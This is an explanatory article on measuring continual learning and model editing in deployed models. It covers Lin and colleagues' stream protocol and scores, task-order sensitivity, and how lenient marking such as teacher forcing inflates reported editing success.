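# Measuring continual learning: error fixing, knowledge retention, cumulative success and generalisation

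## Updating a deployed model and what there is to measure

Continual learning is the study of machine-learning systems that keep learning as new data arrives. Most models in use are neural networks that a developer trains on a large, fixed collection of examples, and their parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine their output) do not change after release. Users still find mistakes, however. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the usual remedy in industry, which is to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically on all the data, old and new. This is expensive and slow. Small, frequent updates would be cheaper, but any of them can break something that used to work, so the purpose of measurement is to find out whether an update has done so.

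### A question-answering service and its errors

For example, a company might run a question-answering service. A user submits a question with a passage of text, and the model returns the words in the passage that answer it. The company trained its model on questions that annotators wrote while looking at encyclopedia articles. The public instead sends fragments typed into a search box, quiz trivia, and questions that need two facts from different paragraphs. The model gets many more of these wrong. Every evening, staff collect the day's wrong answers, write down the right ones, and use these corrections to update the model before morning.

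Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the parts of this situation in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*. The model the company first released is the upstream model, f0, and its training data is the upstream data. The questions that arrive after release form the query stream, which comes in batches called episodes, each one day long in the example. The current model answers the whole episode first. The questions it got wrong then form that day's part of the error stream, and the update uses only these. The first day's update produces a new model, f1, which answers the second day's questions, and so on.

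Training on errors alone reflects the expense of annotation. A busy service receives far more questions than anyone could check, but a wrong answer often prompts a complaint. Lin and colleagues count every wrong answer in the episode as a known error, whereas a real company would miss the ones that no user noticed or reported. The error stream also depends on the model. Two companies that receive identical questions but update their models differently could be correcting quite different mistakes by the second week, which makes it harder to compare how well each fixes its own.

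Distribution shift is the gap between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives, and questions from outside the training distribution are called "out-of-distribution". In Lin and colleagues' setting the shift is irregular, as it would be for the company. Encyclopedia-style questights still make up much of the traffic in the first days and then dwindle, several unfamiliar kinds of question appear on the same day, and nobody announces when the mixture changes. But the correct answer to any given question stays the same.

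That last condition does not always hold. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that sorts United States Supreme Court documents by topic, under rules that changed over the decades. When the right answer changes, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong, so anyone scoring retention needs an up-to-date answer key.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

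Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning, quickly and drastically, when they train on something new. It happens because old and new knowledge share the same parameters, and training moves these towards values that suit the new examples but are likely to be worse for the old ones. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks forgot drastically after only a little training on new data. Some researchers in the 1980s had expected the damage to be mild, on the theory that many small changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both sets of examples when they are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

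The company's model can forget in two ways. After a week of trivia corrections, it may start to miss encyclopedia questions that it handled well at release. It may also lose Monday's corrections by Friday.

Accounts differ on how serious forgetting still is for large language models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining (the long first phase of training on broad data) have reduced forgetting substantially without eliminating it. Its main evidence is that developers already put language models through several very different phases of training, which could not work if each phase wiped out the last. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models of one to seven billion parameters, continued instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) eroded domain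 knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that the larger models in that range lost more. The two positions may be compatible, since a carefully tuned pipeline differs from plain training on one dataset after another. A company that updates its model every night is probably doing something closer to the latter, so it cannot safely assume that size will prevent forgetting.

A system can always avoid forgetting by not learning anything new. Stability is the ability to keep what has been learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn new things. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) write that brains and artificial networks constantly lose stored knowledge if they have too much plasticity, and learn new material poorly if they have too much stability. The company faces this trade-off every evening when it decides how hard to train on the day's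 errors.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A single accuracy figure on a sensible test is fairly informative for a model that never changes, but it can hide almost everything of interest about a model that changes every night. Van de Ven and colleagues give an extreme example of two models that are trained on two tasks in order and both average 50%. One has forgotten the first task, so it scores 0% on that task and 100% on the second. The other has failed to learn the second task, so it scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

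Gains and losses can also cancel within a single test. If an update fixes twelve answers and breaks ten, the total rises by two, but that doesn't help users who relied on the ten. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. In one of their examples, a version of the Qwen language model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the next version named the howler monkey.

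The timing of a test affects what it measures. If staff used a question for last night's update, a correct answer this morning may be simple memorisation. The model's first attempt at that question, before anyone had corrected it, is a better measure of how well the service works for its users. But a good score on first attempts may have nothing to do with learning, because the upstream model might have done equally well or the week's questions might have been easy. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced a "gain" measure to separate what a system learned from experience from what it could already do. The simplest safeguard of this kind is a frozen baseline, which is the same system run over the same stream with learning turned off.

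So an evaluator has to put several questions to each update:

- Does the updated model now give the right answer to the errors that users just reported? (The error-fixing rate.)
- Does it still answer old questions correctly, both those in the upstream data and those from earlier days? (Upstream knowledge retention and online knowledge retention.)
- Is the service succeeding more often as queries arrive, counting only its first attempt at each one? (The cumulative success rate.)
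- Will it do better on questions of the same kinds that nobody has asked yet? (Knowledge generalisation.)

### Where the scores come from

Lin and colleagues, from Facebook AI Research and the University of Southern California, devised the five scores in brackets and presented them at the 2022 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They objected that research on continual learning mostly used sequences of separate tasks, which bear little resemblance to what a model encounters after deployment.

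A common example of such a sequence is Split MNIST, which uses a well-known set of handwritten digit images. The network first learns to tell zero from one, then two from three, and so on through five tasks with a clear boundary after each. Researchers like this arrangement because it lets them study one effect at a time. Lin and colleagues objected that the shifts are sudden, that earlier material never comes back, and that there is no error stream, so the learner trains on everything in the next task, including examples it already gets right. An earlier benchmark, OSAKA, had already removed the task boundaries, but it drew each step's data from one source at a time, while Lin and colleagues' procedure mixes several sources within every episode.

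In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be wary of task sequences: a stream of data has no boundaries of its own, so researchers decide where to divide it. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted smoothly over time. When they divided the same drift into shorter tasks, keeping total computation the same, the pattern of forgetting changed. Update episodes also divide a stream of data, so a service that updates nightly and one that updates monthly could get different scores on identical questions. Readers therefore need to know the episode length to interpret these scores.

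The second related tradition is model editing, which starts from a single mistake. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, framed the problem as correcting a model's error on one sample without changing its behaviour on others. Later work studied long series of edits, each building on the ones before, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines as sequential or lifelong editing. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) applies this to a data stream, editing the model each time it makes a mistake.

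By this point the two traditions measure similar things. Hartvigsen and colleagues require that after every edit the model answers the corrected input properly, stays accurate on earlier edits, and behaves as before on its training data. These requirements correspond to error fixing and both kinds of retention. The traditions differ mainly in what they count as generalising. An editor's correction should carry over to similar inputs, such as a rewording of the same question, while Lin and colleagues' score covers the whole range of questions that the same sources might produce.

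### Replay, regularisation and editing

Replay means keeping older examples and training on some of them again alongside the new ones. The company would mix each evening's errors with a sample of encyclopedia questions and past corrections. This takes storage and extra computation. It also requires the old data, which an outside operator of a proprietary model often doesn't have.

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the parameters move away from their earlier values, and it uses no old examples. Some versions penalise all movement equally, while others, such as elastic weight consolidation, penalise movement more in parameters that seem to matter for earlier learning. But nobody has a reliable way to identify those parameters.

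Model editing makes a small change aimed at particular questions. GRACE, Hartvigsen and colleagues' method, leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a codebook to one layer. Each codebook entry pairs the internal representation of a corrected input with a replacement value. If a new input's representation is close enough to a stored one, the model uses the replacement value; otherwise it runs as before.

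### Weights, memory or context

A deployed model can be updated without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels at which a system can learn after release. At the first level, the system learns in context. Information builds up within a session, affects later responses, and disappears when the session ends. At the second level, the system writes to an external store that lasts across sessions, while its weights stay fixed. At the third level, the weights themselves change.

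Pacchiardi and colleagues defined these levels for systems that adapt continually and by themselves, excluding one-off fine-tuning and new releases by a provider. The distinction still applies reasonably well to a company that updates its model by hand. Staff could paste recent corrections into the text that the model reads before each question, file them in a database for the service to search, or train the model on them. GRACE is somewhere between the last two, since its codebook is a kind of store but is inside the network and gets its values by training. Hou and colleagues describe the field as moving from changing weights towards changing the memory, skill libraries and interaction rules around a model.

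The same questions apply at every level, because an update that leaves the weights unchanged can still fail in all of these ways. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that storing an observation accurately does not guarantee that an agent will retrieve or use it. The company's database may hold the right correction while the service still gives the wrong answer, so the only real check on error fixing is to ask the question again. A search may also bring up a correction meant for a similar-looking question and spoil an answer that f0 had right. Space in the context is limited, so older corrections pasted into it eventually drop out. One practical advantage of fixed weights is that staff can delete a bad entry and restore the earlier behaviour, provided they notice the damage.

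## Building the stream, the baselines and the held-out data

A company can test an update method before using it on the live service. It sends questions it already has answers to through a copy of the model in episodes, as if users were asking them, and the method corrects the copy after each episode. All five scores come from a run like this, and they can change a lot depending on how the evaluator builds it.

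### The steps of a test run

In the protocol of Lin and colleagues, every episode t goes through the same four steps:

1. The current model, f(t−1), answers all the questions in the episode, Q(t).
2. The evaluator collects the errors, E(t).
3. The update method uses E(t) to turn f(t−1) into f(t).
4. The evaluator scores f(t). The new model answers E(t) again, which gives the error-fixing rate, and then answers questions from the upstream data, from earlier episodes and from the held-out set. The cumulative success rate needs no new answers, because step 2 already recorded which first attempts failed.

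To save computation, Lin and colleagues run the retention tests only periodically, on a sample of the old questions.

If the model is updated before it answers, it has already trained on the questions that should test it. Every method that Lin and colleagues tried corrected more than 95% of its errors immediately after training on them, so a success rate measured in this order would be high even if users kept getting wrong answers.

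A less obvious mistake is to list the errors once, using f0, and reuse that list throughout, which is possible because the evaluator has the whole stream and its answers in advance. After a few updates, the list will include questions that the current model already gets right and omit questions that it now gets wrong because of recent updates. The method then trains on the wrong material, and the error-fixing rate counts answers that were already correct as fixed.

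A test of online retention should cover only the episodes before the current one. Lin and colleagues stop at episode t−1 when they score it. Including episode t would add errors the model had just trained on, and at t=2 that episode would make up half the test.

### How the algorithm fills an episode

A real query log has only one history. To get many streams with known properties, Lin and colleagues sample them from pools of questions. One pool, V0, holds questions of the same kind as the upstream data. The others, V1 to VN, each hold questions from one unfamiliar source. The evaluator chooses the number of episodes T, the number of questions per episode b, and three settings that control the mixture:

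- **α** sets how fast familiar questions disappear. Episode t contains b × α^(t−1) of them, rounded to a whole number.
- **β** is the probability that the main unfamiliar source stays the same as in the previous episode. Otherwise the algorithm switches to another one.
- **γ** is the share of the unfamiliar questions that comes from the main source. The rest come from all the other unfamiliar sources pooled together.

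In episode 10, with b=64, α=0.9 and γ=0.8, the number of familiar questions is 64 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 24.8, which rounds to 25 and leaves 39 unfamiliar ones. The main source supplies 0.8 × 39 = 31.2 of these, which rounds to 31, and the other sources supply the remaining 8. Lin and colleagues' notation means rounding to the nearest whole number. Code that rounds down would give 24 familiar questions, 32 from the main source and 8 from the others. If quiz trivia was the main source in episode 9 and β is 0.5, there is an even chance that the 31 questions are trivia again.

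The same calculation for other episodes shows how the mixture moves:

| Episode | Familiar | Main unfamiliar source | Other unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 42 | 18 | 4 |
| 10 | 25 | 31 | 8 |
| 20 | 9 | 44 | 11 |
| 30 | 3 | 49 | 12 |
| 50 | 0 | 51 | 13 |

The first episode contains only familiar questions, and from episode 48 onwards there are none. In a run of 100 episodes, familiar questions make up about a tenth of the total. During the second half, a model could therefore forget how to answer the encyclopedia questions without any effect on its success with incoming queries. Only the retention tests, which go back to old questions, would detect this.

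The names of the settings are a little confusing. Lin and colleagues call β a transition probability, but a higher β means fewer transitions. The main source lasts 1/(1−β) episodes on average, which is two episodes at β=0.5 and ten at β=0.9. They describe γ as controlling diversity, but a higher γ means less diversity. With five unfamiliar sources of similar size, γ=0.2 gives each about a fifth of the unfamiliar questions, so no source dominates and β hardly matters.

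The pseudocode does not specify whether the algorithm can draw the same question twice. An evaluator should probably prevent repeats across the whole stream, because asking a question again after the model has been corrected on it does not test a first attempt.

### The data and settings of the 2022 study

Lin and colleagues used MRQA-19, a benchmark that puts six reading-comprehension datasets into one format. The upstream data is the training portion of SQuAD, a dataset of questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia passages. V0 is SQuAD's development portion, which its creators set aside for testing during development. The familiar questions in the stream come from V0, so the model has not seen them before, although it was trained on other SQuAD questions.

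The development portions of the other datasets supply the unfamiliar questions. Natural Questions contains real search queries, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and SearchQA and TriviaQA contain quiz questions. Lin and colleagues count five such datasets but name only these four. Their citation for TriviaQA is the NewsQA paper, and NewsQA is the sixth MRQA dataset, so they probably left it out by accident.

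The language model was BART-base, which is small by current standards. Lin and colleagues report that their general findings also held in preliminary runs with BART-large, which was about five times slower. The standard stream had T=100, b=64, α=0.9, β=0.5 and γ=0.8, totalling 6,400 questions.

Every update method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Choosing them on the streams that produce the final scores would favour whichever method had the most settings to adjust. Lin and colleagues therefore sampled 32 validation streams for choosing settings and 8 test streams for reporting results. They chose each method's settings by the average of its final overall score and its final error-fixing rate on the validation streams, then ran every method on the same 8 test streams with five random seeds, for 40 runs per method. However, both sets of streams draw on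 the same pools, so a question could appear in a validation stream and a test stream. Dividing the pools first would prevent this overlap.

The held-out set, H, must come from the same sources as the stream but contain none of its questions. The website for Lin and colleagues' work on continual model refinement (CMR) has one script that samples both the streams and the evaluation sets. For a company building its own test, the safest approach is to set H aside before sampling anything else and to divide the data by passage. Several SQuAD questions often share a passage, so correcting the model on one could help it answer the others, and that improvement would have little to do with how it handles unseen material.

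Changing the stream settings can affect a result more than changing the method. Lin and colleagues ran methods tuned on the standard streams with other values of β and γ. Plain fine-tuning's overall score exceeded the frozen model's by between 15.8 and 23.4 points. At the standard settings, the five methods compared gained between 15.8 and 21.6 points. The best method also varied with the settings. A company would do well to estimate α, β and γ from its own logs, then try values on either side.

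### The frozen model and offline refining

Lin and colleagues ran two reference systems alongside the update methods. The first, a frozen baseline, repeats its mistakes, so its error-fixing rate is zero. Its accuracy stays at 80.27% on the upstream data and 31.25% on the held-out set.

The frozen model's cumulative success rate falls during the run even though the model does not change. It averages 44.95% over the run and ends at 35.44%, because familiar questions are concentrated in the early episodes. Someone who saw only this curve might conclude that the model was deteriorating, so a learning system is best compared with the frozen model at the same point in the same stream.

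The frozen run also provides a check on the measurements, because online retention and cumulative success both equal the accuracy of f0 on all earlier episodes when the model never changes. Lin and colleagues report final values of 36.13% for online retention and 35.44% for cumulative success. The 0.7-point gap presumably comes from testing retention on a sample, and it gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to be worth discussing.

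An update method that cannot beat the frozen model on incoming or held-out questions is not worth running, so the frozen model's scores on those questions serve as a floor. For upstream retention, the frozen model's 80.27% is closer to a target, because an update can easily push retention below it, as plain fine-tuning did.

The second reference system is offline refining. Lin and colleagues collected every error that f0 made across the stream, added a subset of the upstream data, and trained f0 once on the combination. The refined model scored 83.78% on upstream retention, 93.75% on online retention, 93.81% on cumulative success and 56.17% on held-out questions.

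For cumulative success, the offline model's score does not seem to be an upper limit for update methods, because the model does not exist until the stream is over and so cannot have answered any query on arrival. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they computed the 93.81%, and on the web page CMR's *Evaluation Protocol & Analysis* they describe this run as "not an online learning method". The most likely explanation is that they tested the finished model on the stream's questions, nearly two thirds of which were errors it had just trained on. The near-identical score for online retention, which is also accuracy on past questions, supports this inference.

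On this reading, the offline model's 56.17% on held-out questions is a better guide to how it would do with new ones, and its 93.81% is not an upper bound on success on arrival. The offline run's overall score of 81.88% has the same problem because it averages in the 93.81%. While the errors were accumulating, users would have been dealing with f0, which has a success rate of 35.44%. Replacing the 93.81% with that figure lowers the overall score to about 67%.

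### How many orders, and which ones

Two streams with identical settings can still present their sources in different orders. Repeating a run with new random seeds does not show how much the order matters, because a new seed can change the training without changing the order. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) separated the effects of order and seed by comparing runs that shared an order but used different seeds with runs on a reshuffled order. They found that order significantly affected performance.

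Task order can have a large effect on measured accuracy. *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022) tests models that answer questions about images on five task orders, each ending with a different task. The final accuracy of plain fine-tuning varied by more than 15% across these orders. With elastic weight consolidation it still varied by 10%, while replay made it less sensitive to order. When the researchers divided the questions by subject instead, average accuracy barely depended on order, but accuracy on some subjects, such as animals and sports, varied far more. A stable average across orders can therefore hide large differences in accuracy for particular users.

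Researchers usually test three to five random orders and report the mean and standard deviation. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that this gives a badly incomplete picture. The paper studies class-incremental learning, in which an image classifier learns new categories a few at a time. Splitting N classes into K tasks of M classes each gives N!/(M!)^K possible orders. Six classes in three pairs give 90, few enough to run them all.

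For L2P, a method that adapts a pretrained network through small learned prompts, accuracy on six classes from the CIFAR-100 image dataset ranged from 71.83% in the worst order to 92.50% in the best. Three random orders, generated from seeds common in the field, gave a range of only 83.83% to 87.33%. The small sample also reversed the worst-case ranking of two other methods. Elastic weight consolidation had a true worst case of 12.50%, lower than the 16.83% for DER, which expands the network as it learns. In the three random orders, its lowest score was 26.17%, higher than DER's 24.17%.

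Three orders unsurprisingly miss the extremes, since three random draws from 90 have only a one in thirty chance of including the single worst order. The usual formula also divides by three where an unbiased estimate would divide by two, which makes the variance a third too small on average. Lai and colleagues also claim that random sampling biases the mean, but this is less convincing. Sampling orders uniformly at random gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, although any particular three may miss it by chance. However, everyone who reuses the same seeds on the same dataset repeats the same chance error.

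Their alternative, EDGE, looks for an easy order and a hard one on purpose. It relies on their observation that most methods do worse when consecutive tasks are dissimilar. The procedure needs only the names of the classes:

1. CLIP, a model that links text and images, turns each class name into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the classes are.
2. For the hard order, EDGE groups similar classes into the same task (apples with pears, say), which leaves the tasks unlike one another.
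3. It starts with the task least similar to the rest and keeps adding the least similar task that remains. It repeats this for several ways of grouping the classes and keeps the order with the lowest total similarity between neighbouring tasks.
4. For the easy order it does the reverse, spreading similar classes across tasks and putting similar tasks next to each other.

The evaluator then runs the method on the hard order, the easy order and one random order. For L2P this gave a range of 72.83% to 92.00%, very close to the true range. But for DER, EDGE's worst-case estimate of 26.35% was further from the true 16.83% than the estimate from random orders.

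In a larger test on photographs of birds, Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random orders. Only six scored below EDGE's hard order, at 58.5%, and none scored above its easy order, at 72.3%. EDGE can therefore find near-worst cases with little compute, but the standard deviation of its three runs is hard to interpret because two of them are near the extremes. If the accuracies follow roughly a bell curve, as they did in the small experiment, the standard deviation across all orders is probably below three points. EDGE's three runs, at 58.5%, 72.3% and somewhere in between, have a standard deviation of more than five points. It would be better to report the hard and easy accuracies themselves.

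Random sampling is also more practical than Lai and colleagues suggest. With 100 classes in ten tasks there are about 10^92 orders, and they calculate that 20,000 or so random orders would guarantee an estimate of the mean accurate to within ten points with 95% confidence. Far fewer are enough. Their proof divides the permitted chance of failure among all possible orders, which is unnecessary for estimating a single mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives about 185 for the same guarantee. In Lai and colleagues' 90-order experiment, five or six random orders described the distribution as well as EDGE's three.

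Most of the effect of task order can come from which task is first. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports results for all 24 orders of four tasks in motion forecasting, which means predicting how things will move. Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in two of the measures (error on the current task and the later change in error on earlier tasks). The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of that effect, because a model trained from scratch on the smallest task learned it badly. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as ordinary variation between training runs.

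Order may matter less for the question-answering company's streams than in these experiments, because its model is already trained at the start and the sampling algorithm mixes several sources into most episodes. The company can check this with little extra work. Lin and colleagues' eight test streams already vary the order of the main sources at random, so reporting the worst stream next to the average takes no extra runs. The company could then add one stream modelled on EDGE, in which each main source is as unlike the previous one as possible, and run every candidate method on it.

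## Scoring whether known errors are fixed

To calculate the simplest of the five scores, the evaluator asks the updated model the same questions that the previous version just got wrong. Lin and colleagues define the error-fixing rate for episode t as:

EFR(t) = Acc(f(t), E(t)) = (questions in E(t) that f(t) answers correctly) ÷ (all questions in E(t))

If the company's model gave 30 wrong answers on Monday and the updated model gets 27 of those questions right, the rate is 90%. The rate is undefined for an episode with no errors. Lin and colleagues average the rate over episodes, which gives an episode with few errors as much weight as one with many. A model that fixes 5 of 10 errors in one episode and 90 of 90 in the next averages 75%, although it fixes 95% of all its errors.

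Researchers in model editing call the corresponding score "reliability" or "success rate", meaning the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. For a single edit this is the same as EFR, but in a long series the two can differ a lot, because researchers often test the edits only after making all of them. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) uses this approach for its main tests. A low score from such a test could mean that the corrections never worked, or that later edits undid them.

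### Why a higher rate can belong to a worse method

Suppose two update methods run on the same stream. Method A makes 20 errors in an episode and fixes 19 of them, a rate of 95%. Method B makes 40 errors and fixes 39, or 97.5%. B scores higher even though both leave one error unfixed and B gave users twice as many wrong answers.

EFR is hard to compare across methods because each method has its own denominator. A good method already answers the easy questions correctly, so its remaining errors tend to be harder, which may lower its rate further. Lin and colleagues therefore left EFR out of their overall average, which combines only scores that use the same questions for every method.

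Their results show that EFR is of little use for comparing update methods. All 14 versions of the methods they ran on the stream had an EFR between 96.2% and 97.5%. The version with the best final overall score, a combination of replay and regularisation, had the lowest EFR. Plain fine-tuning had the worst overall score and the fourth-highest EFR.

We can estimate the number of errors behind these rates from the cumulative success rates. Plain fine-tuning made about 2,950 errors per run and left roughly 80 of them unfixed after the next update. The combined method made about 2,700 and left roughly 100 unfixed. Most users would presumably prefer the combined method, since it made about 250 fewer errors and left only about 25 more unfixed.

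EFR is still useful for checking that an update worked at all. A model that has just trained on a question should usually get it right, so an EFR of 60% probably means the learning rate was too low or something in the pipeline broke. To compare methods, the company should report the number of errors made and the number left unfixed alongside the percentage.

It could also compare methods on identical errors. The first episode of any stream allows this, because every method starts from f0 and so has the same list of errors to fix. In Lin and colleagues' streams, however, that episode contains only familiar questions and probably about a dozen errors. A better test would apply each method once to a fresh copy of f0, using the same few hundred errors from all the sources.

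Choosing which edits to count after seeing the results is less satisfactory. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) measures how often an edited model contradicts its own new answer, and counts only edits that initially succeeded. Without this restriction, a method that rarely changed anything would appear consistent. But the restriction means each method is scored on a different set of edits, and a weak method's set may contain mostly easy ones. Counting only the edits that succeeded with every method would avoid this.

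### The gap between usual and realistic marking

Someone also has to decide whether the new answer is right, and research on model editing has often been very generous about this. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how generous. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and tried to correct three language models on the questions that each one got wrong. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, and there were six editing methods:

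- **FT-M** fine-tunes part of the model on the correct answer.
- **MEND** trains a second network to turn each correction into a change of weights.
- **ROME** finds the layer that seems to hold a fact and rewrites one of its weight matrices.
- **MEMIT** extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once.
- **GRACE** is the codebook method described earlier.
- **WISE** adds a second memory for edits and a router that chooses between the two.

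Yang and colleagues first made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model. The methods fixed an average of 95.6% of errors under the usual marking and 38.9% under realistic marking. Under realistic marking, ROME fixed between 56% and 69%, depending on the model, and GRACE fixed less than 2%. The paper's abstract gives 38.5%, which is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.

Little of the gap arises because QAEdit is somewhat harder than its predecessors. When the marking changed, the average also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on the older ZsRE benchmark and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

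### Four sources of inflation

The usual test of an edit prompts the model with exactly the text used to make the edit. A live service normally puts other text around a question, such as instructions. To make the prompt realistic, Yang and colleagues added a line asking the model to answer the question, and labels for the question and the answer.

**Teacher forcing.** A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, those earlier tokens are the model's own. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct ones instead. If x is the question, y the correct answer and ŷ the model's output, the j-th token is:

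- free generation: ŷ(j) = the most probable token given x and ŷ(1), …, ŷ(j−1)
- teacher forcing: ŷ(j) = the most probable token given x and y(1), …, y(j−1)

For example, QAEdit includes the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Suppose a model would answer "Albert Einstein", and each word is one token. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model correctly predicts "Conrad". Given "Wilhelm Conrad", it predicts "Röntgen". The model gets two of the three words right, although a user would have read "Albert Einstein".

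Edited models often produce the right answer and then keep going. One of Yang and colleagues' models kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". If the evaluator cuts the output to the number of tokens in the correct answer, both replies are marked correct. In real use the model has to stop by itself, usually at a full stop, a line break or a special end marker.

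The usual score gives partial credit because it is the share of tokens that match the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt" would score two thirds. Yang and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each answer as correct or incorrect.

They tested these choices separately on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 QAEdit questions and five of the methods. The table below arranges their results so that each row adds one change to the row above. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of the five methods.

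| Marking | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marking | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| No partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

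The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. Letting the model stop by itself lowers the score by 20 points here, but by 61 without the added instruction, because the instruction helps the model finish its answer. Under natural stopping, every method except GRACE did better with the instruction than without it. So an identical prompt raises the score when the other generous choices are also in place, but not in every setup.

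Re-asking the identical question is also fair in a test of error fixing, because that is the question the user reported. Generalisation tests measure whether the correction carries over to a rewording. But it is unrealistic to leave out the text that the live service puts around the question. GRACE's loss probably occurs because the added instruction moves the question's internal representation too far from the one stored in the codebook. A company that controls its own prompt can make the correction with that text in place, which might prevent much of the loss.

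### A thousand edits in a row

A deployed model accumulates corrections, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another on questions that all three models had got wrong. FT-M fixed 40.5% on average under realistic marking. They report an average of 9.3% for all the other methods, but this seems to be a slip, because their results average 9.3% only if FT-M is included and about 2.8% without it.

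MEND scored zero throughout. It had learned to predict weight changes for the original model, and its predictions no longer suited the model once edits had altered it. Making the edits in batches, as a company with nightly updates would, did not help much. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M, MEND and MEMIT each fixed fewer than 30% of the 1,000 errors at every batch size tested.

GRACE scored 1.000 on all three models for locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. But it fixed only about 2% of the errors, so under this marking it was almost indistinguishable from a frozen model. FT-M fixed the most errors but preserved between 0.4% and 20.4% of unrelated answers.

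These are older methods, tested on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also left out methods that put corrections in the model's context, and they acknowledge that these may do better on question answering.

### What editing research reports in 2026

Newer methods do considerably better under free generation, although the gap between the two kinds of marking remains. Jung and colleagues introduced GLIME, which trains on each correction together with a few earlier ones and general examples of good and bad responses. They report both kinds of marking for GLIME and AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlphaEdit tries to confine its changes to directions that do not affect existing knowledge. Each cell gives the percentage after all the edits, first under teacher forcing and then under free generation.

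| Method | MQuAKE, Llama | MQuAKE, Qwen | ZsRE, Llama | ZsRE, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7 → 83.0 | 95.8 → 77.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 94.8 → 41.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 → 60.4 | 98.6 → 20.1 | 88.2 → 53.8 | 98.4 → 35.4 |
| GRACE | 31.0 → 3.5 | 34.9 → 5.0 | 37.8 → 2.1 | 41.4 → 2.4 |

How answers are marked can change which method scores higher. On Qwen, AlphaEdit scores higher than GLIME on both benchmarks under teacher forcing but lower on both under free generation, where it trails by 57 points on MQuAKE.

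Jung and colleagues also tested the unedited Llama model with teacher forcing. It scored 20.0% on the new MQuAKE answers and 33.1% on the new ZsRE answers, so GRACE's 37.8% on ZsRE is only 4.7 points better than no editing. Reliability scores based on teacher forcing need to be compared with this baseline, because it can be far above zero.

Their free-generation test is itself fairly lenient, because it counts an answer as correct if the target text appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens. After 1,000 edits, WISE responded to a prompt about a film director's citizenship by repeating "Canada", which passes this test. When GPT-4o judged the meaning of the answers instead, GLIME's score fell from 83.0% to 77.5%. The MQuAKE edits are also deliberately false, such as the claim that jazz comes from Indonesia. Overwriting something the model knows may be harder or easier than correcting a real mistake,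 so these rates may not apply to the company's service.

Other recent papers still report scores that are weak evidence of what a user would read. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 91.3% on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits. An edit counts as a success if the model gives the target its highest probability, so the score doesn't test answers the model generates freely.

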